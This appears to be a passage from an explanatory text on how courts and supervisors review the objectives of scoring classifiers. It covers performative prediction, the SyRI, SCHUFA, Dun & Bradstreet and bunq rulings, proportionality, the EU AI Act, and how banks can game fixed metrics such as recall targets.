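Researchers have also studied whether a rule can encourage real improvement. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing such a rule requires knowing which features cause the outcome. A predictive model alone can't identify these features, since neighbourhood and driving practice might predict accidents equally well.

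Retraining on recent data is the usual response when a model gets worse, but it may not solve the problem. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, analyses what happens when each new model changes the data for the next one. Suppose a lender raises its threshold by 10 points, then responds to borrowers' reactions with further rises, each half as large as the one before. The rises of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20, and the threshold settles. If each rise is instead 20% larger than the one before, the threshold never settles. The paper proves that repeated retraining settles on a model when people's reactions are mild enough. Even then, that model fits the behaviour it has itself produced, and a different model might have led to less harm.

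People adapt to a secret rule more slowly, but secrecy also stops honest people from learning what to improve or spotting a mistake. EU law favours openness in consumer credit and secrecy in money-laundering reports, though launderers can still learn about the rule from which payments go through.

A bank can't tell from its own records whether launderers who no longer trigger alerts have given up or moved to another bank. An authority that receives reports from many banks could look for customers who reappear elsewhere. It could also introduce the classifier at some banks first and see whether suspicious activity rises at the others.

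## How courts and supervisors review the chosen objective

Courts and supervisors usually first see a classifier after a firm or agency has started using it, often because somebody has complained. They can ask for several kinds of evidence to examine its objective.

| Part of the objective | What the reviewer can ask for | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | The statute, the contract, the design papers | Whether the law allows this use |
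| Label | Its definition, and a sample of labelled cases | Whether it records the harm or only an earlier decision |
| Error costs | Loss weights, threshold, staffing plans | Whose losses the firm counted |
| Metrics | Test results for each group and period | Whether the test labels are better than the training labels |
| Effects | Trials, complaints, later outcomes | Whether acting on the scores reduces harm |

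The law's purpose is usually public, but most of the other evidence is in the firm's own records. Even one figure from those records can help. For example, a reviewer can use a bank's threshold for calibrated scores to work out how much worse the bank considers a miss than a false alarm, and can ask who decided that.

### The proportionality test

European courts use the proportionality test to judge measures that limit a fundamental right, such as privacy, for a legitimate aim. The measure must be suitable (it helps achieve the aim), necessary (no less intrusive measure would be as effective) and balanced (its benefits justify the harm to the people it affects).

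Suppose a benefits office has 100,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 commit fraud, and staff can check 2,000 of them. The office compares two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of personal data used | 17 | 5 |
| Frauds found | 600 | 580 |
| Honest claimants checked | 1,400 | 1,420 |

Both models look suitable if the label records fraud, since 2,000 random checks would find only about 20 frauds. If the label instead records inaccurate claims, as in the British case, the office has shown only that the models are suitable for correcting payments.

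Whether the extra data is necessary depends on the alternatives. If one in ten of the next claimants on Model B's list is committing fraud, staff could find the missing 20 frauds by checking 200 more people, 180 of them honest. The reviewer has to decide whether the office should make these extra checks instead of using 12 more categories of data about 100,000 people.

The balance depends heavily on what happens to the 1,400 honest claimants. A phone call is a small burden, but six weeks without benefits could lead someone to lose their home. The same model and threshold can therefore be proportionate for one action but not for another.

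### The SyRI welfare-fraud ruling

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link files from different public bodies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Several civil-society organisations sued, and in February 2020 The Hague District Court (2020) considered whether the SyRI legislation complied with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

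The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, which were so broad that the court found it hard to imagine any personal data they left out. The State explained that the system gave people points for certain risk indicators and ignored anyone whose total was below a cut-off. The State kept the indicators secret so that people couldn't change their behaviour to avoid detection.

The court accepted SyRI's aim, and nobody disputed the State's figures of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court replied that human rights case law didn't require the State to establish the system's effectiveness beforehand. It found that SyRI was not an unsuitable instrument.

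The SyRI legislation failed the balancing test because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The State said its inspectorate had validated the risk models, but the court saw no evidence of how, so it couldn't tell whether the models treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. That was a real risk, since the State had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Staff removed false positives by hand, but the final selection was also secret. The government didn't have to tell people when it filed a risk report on them, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all its data.

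The court ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says the government did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

The court reviewed SyRI's purpose and safeguards, but not its scoring. It also declined to order the State to disclose the risk models, partly because the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure. Some of the scoring deserved review. For example, the State said that rarer indicators earned more points. Suppose 1% of benefit claimants rent several garages and 10% of those commit fraud, while 5% have conflicting address records and 30% of those commit fraud. Renting several garages would earn more points, although conflicting address records would be the better sign of fraud.

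A government could correct most of the faults the court found by publishing its indicators, using less data and appointing an independent reviewer. Its model might still be bad at finding fraud, but these changes would let outsiders show it.

### Credit scores as automated decisions

Private companies also keep their scoring methods secret. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA. She then asked the agency what data it held about her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. According to Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%. It outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that lenders made the decisions.

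Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. Genicot traces this right to a 1978 French law. Critics had attacked GAMIN, a French government system that used facts such as the parents' occupation to identify children who needed medical or social help. They objected because it labelled children from poor families more often.

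*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU), held that the credit agency SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

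Scoring that counts as a decision is illegal unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The same score may count as a decision at a bank that rejects everyone below 80%, but not at one where a loan officer weighs it against other evidence. A scoring agency therefore needs to know how its customers use its scores.

The Court didn't review SCHUFA's target variable, weights or error rates, but it said that a national law authorising such decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures to prevent discrimination and minimise the risk of errors. That requirement doesn't settle whether a wrongful refusal should count as much as a missed default.

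### The explanation owed to the person scored

In a later case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic facts equal weight. The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good.

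An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but CK received nothing more. When she tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert, who said she should get her data, the formula and the value assigned to each factor. The expert said the agency should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the answer.

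In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever trade secrets were at stake.

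This ruling concerned the explanation and did not address the objective. If the agency told CK that she would have passed had she lived at her address for three more years, she could correct a wrong date or argue that the factor was unfair. But she still wouldn't know whether the model predicted unpaid phone bills or defaults on large loans, and large-loan defaults may be a poor guide to whether someone can pay €10 a month. An authority that received the full method could find out, but in an access dispute it decides what to disclose, not whether the agency chose the right target.

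### The bunq ruling

A Dutch case about the online bank bunq came closer to reviewing an operationalisation. Dutch anti-money-laundering law requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with each customer. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, bunq gave each new customer a "regular user profile" developed with data analysis and AI. A typical profile was someone aged 18 to 60 who made up to 150 payments a month and held no more than €10,000. DNB, the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, said that assigning a standard profile was not the same as investigating the customer, and in 2019 ordered bunq to change its methods.

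On 18 October 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal ruled that the law doesn't prescribe how a bank must establish the purpose of an account or monitor payments, so bunq could use its profiles for both. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* adds that a bank may initially rely on assumptions drawn from statistics, as long as it complies with the rest of the law.

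Bunq's press release overstated the ruling by presenting it as a victory for machine learning over a system "resting squarely on the honesty of fraudsters". The tribunal also found that bunq had failed to investigate where customers' money came from and to follow the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, who face a higher risk of bribery. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists a third failure, in identifying the people who ultimately own or control a customer.

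The tribunal reviewed whether a statistical profile could lawfully replace questions to the customer. Allen & Overy report no finding on how many launderers the profiles missed. For example, a 19-year-old who lets criminals move €5,000 through his account in a few payments would fit the typical profile.

DNB later examined how bunq handled individual customers. DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025) announced a €2.6 million penalty for failures between January 2021 and May 2022. In four high-risk customer files, bunq had not properly followed up alerts and other warning signs. It also couldn't show why it had reported some transactions but not similar ones. A recall figure for bunq's model wouldn't have measured these failures, because they came after the model had raised the alert. DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to a court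 the next month.

### Purpose and accuracy under the EU AI Act

None of these courts measured how well a model achieved its protective objective. The EU AI Act will give reviewers more information about the uses it classifies as high-risk, including credit scoring and decisions on eligibility for public benefits. Its list doesn't include ordinary content filters or banks' monitoring of payments for money laundering.

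A provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or puts its name on it, must state the system's intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's other duties depend on that statement. Under Article 9, the provider must identify and reduce the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that Article 10 also covers assumptions about what the data measure.

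If a provider declares that its credit model predicts 90 days of arrears with an AUC of 0.80, a supervisor can check that figure and ask why arrears are the right target. The supervisor can also object if a lender uses the score as proof that borrowers can afford their loans, because the provider didn't test that. But the Act sets no minimum AUC and doesn't specify who should bear which errors. For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider also carries out the required conformity assessment itself.

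These duties don't apply yet. Most of them were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

The Act's ban on "social scoring" has applied since February 2025. Among other things, it prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to that behaviour. Genicot argues the ban could cover some uses of ordinary scores, since the same score can be lawful in one setting and prohibited in another. If courts agree, they could apply a proportionality test to private scoring without waiting for the postponed duties. But the Act's preamble says the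 ban should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, and many lenders will claim that exception.

### Evidence for each claimed use

Mukundan and colleagues want regulators to look beyond accuracy and require an institution to prepare a "Validity Case", which states each claim it makes about people and gives the evidence for it. Their example is an employer that automatically rejects applicants whom a model expects to leave within a year, and whose managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is claiming that the model predicts who will leave, that people who leave lack diligence, and that rejecting them improves recruitment. Good predictions about past employees support only part of the first claim, because the employer never saw whether the applicants it rejected would have left.

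More data may not settle what a score means. Suppose an office has recorded 40 frauds among 1,000 claims. That record fits 50 frauds of which the office detected 80%, but it also fits 200 frauds of which it detected 20%. In general, if o is what the office observes and z is the hidden fact, then

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The office can learn p(o) from its records, but many different versions of q, the link between the records and the truth, fit those records equally well. To choose among them, the office needs other evidence, such as random checks, or a good reason to rule out the alternatives.

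An assessor would then choose among four responses. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reword or withdraw it. If the evidence is too weak, the institution must collect more, narrow the use or stop relying on the claim. If the evidence supports a limited use, the assessor permits only that use. If the evidence contradicts the claim, the institution must suspend the use and reconsider past decisions.

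Mukundan and colleagues derive this duty from a 2017 judgment of the Indian Supreme Court on the right to privacy. They argue that a benefit that depends on an inference should count in a proportionality assessment only as far as the evidence supports the inference. This is stricter than the SyRI ruling, in which the court gave weight to the scale of welfare fraud without evidence that SyRI reduced it. Under their approach, the State would have had to provide that evidence or run only a controlled trial.

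The stricter approach seems right for systems that can deny people jobs or benefits, because the institution can test its claims far more easily than the people it scores can disprove them. However, it may delay a useful system while the developer gathers evidence. Mukundan and colleagues accept that their proposal needs testing, including whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions. They also say that human procedures need equivalent scrutiny. Otherwise, an employer could avoid scrutiny by returning to unstructured interviews.

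Evidence alone doesn't settle how much accuracy is worth giving up for something else. In *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper (2024) observes that machine learning typically trades off reliability and scalability. Because law and policy involve similar trade-offs, Cooper recommends using those to explain the capabilities and risks of machine learning to policymakers.

Suppose a quick model delays each payment by one second and catches 70 of every 100 laundering payments, while a thorough one takes a minute and catches 85. A legislator can decide whether 15 more catches justify making every customer wait longer without understanding either model, but needs to know whether "caught" means that a court confirmed laundering or only that an analyst filed a report.

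Cooper also links randomness in machine learning to the legal idea of arbitrariness. Equally accurate credit models can produce different decisions for the same applicant, so a reviewer could ask how many refusals would change if the lender retrained its model.

### Fixed metrics or case-by-case review

A supervisor could avoid much of this work by setting a number, such as a minimum recall of 90%. Firms would know in advance what they had to achieve, and the supervisor could compare them easily. But firms would start to work towards the number rather than the law's protective goal.

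Suppose a bank has a recall target of 90%, and its model finds 80 of the 100 reported laundering cases in its test data. The bank could improve the model. It could also reclassify 12 of the missed cases as "unclear" and remove them, which would raise recall to 80 / 88, or 91%, without catching anyone else. Or it could lower the model's threshold until recall reached 90%, and overwhelm its analysts with false alarms. Adding a precision target would prevent that, but the bank could meet both targets by reporting only customers who resemble those its model already flags, since these reports become the labels for the next test.

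Case-by-case review is harder to manipulate because the bank doesn't know which files the supervisor will open or what it will ask about them. The supervisor can also consider circumstances that no metric covers, such as whether an analyst had a good reason to close an alert. But four bad files, as in the bunq case, can't show how common a failing is without a total, since four out of ten would be alarming and four out of 1,000 might not be.

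Individual review is also slow. The woman who challenged SCHUFA complained to the data protection authority in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the EU Court's answer. CK, who was refused a €10 phone contract, received the same Court's judgment more than five years after an Austrian court had first ruled in her favour. Both women knew they had been refused, but people with a SyRI risk report often didn't know it existed and so had no reason to complain.

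Fixed metrics work best where a tester can observe the harm directly, as when a car either hits a test dummy or stops in time. They are much less suitable for a duty such as reporting on "reasonable grounds to suspect", where the label is somebody's judgement. For such a duty, a supervisor can use metrics to decide which firms and files to examine, without treating any figure as proof of compliance. A sudden rise in a bank's recall, for instance, would be a reason to look at any cases the bank had removed from its test data.

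A supervisor can also make a performance figure harder to manipulate by keeping the test secret. It could give every bank the same simulated payments, with laundering schemes hidden among them, and change the schemes each year. The banks couldn't remove difficult cases or choose the labels, but the test would cover only the schemes the supervisor thought of.
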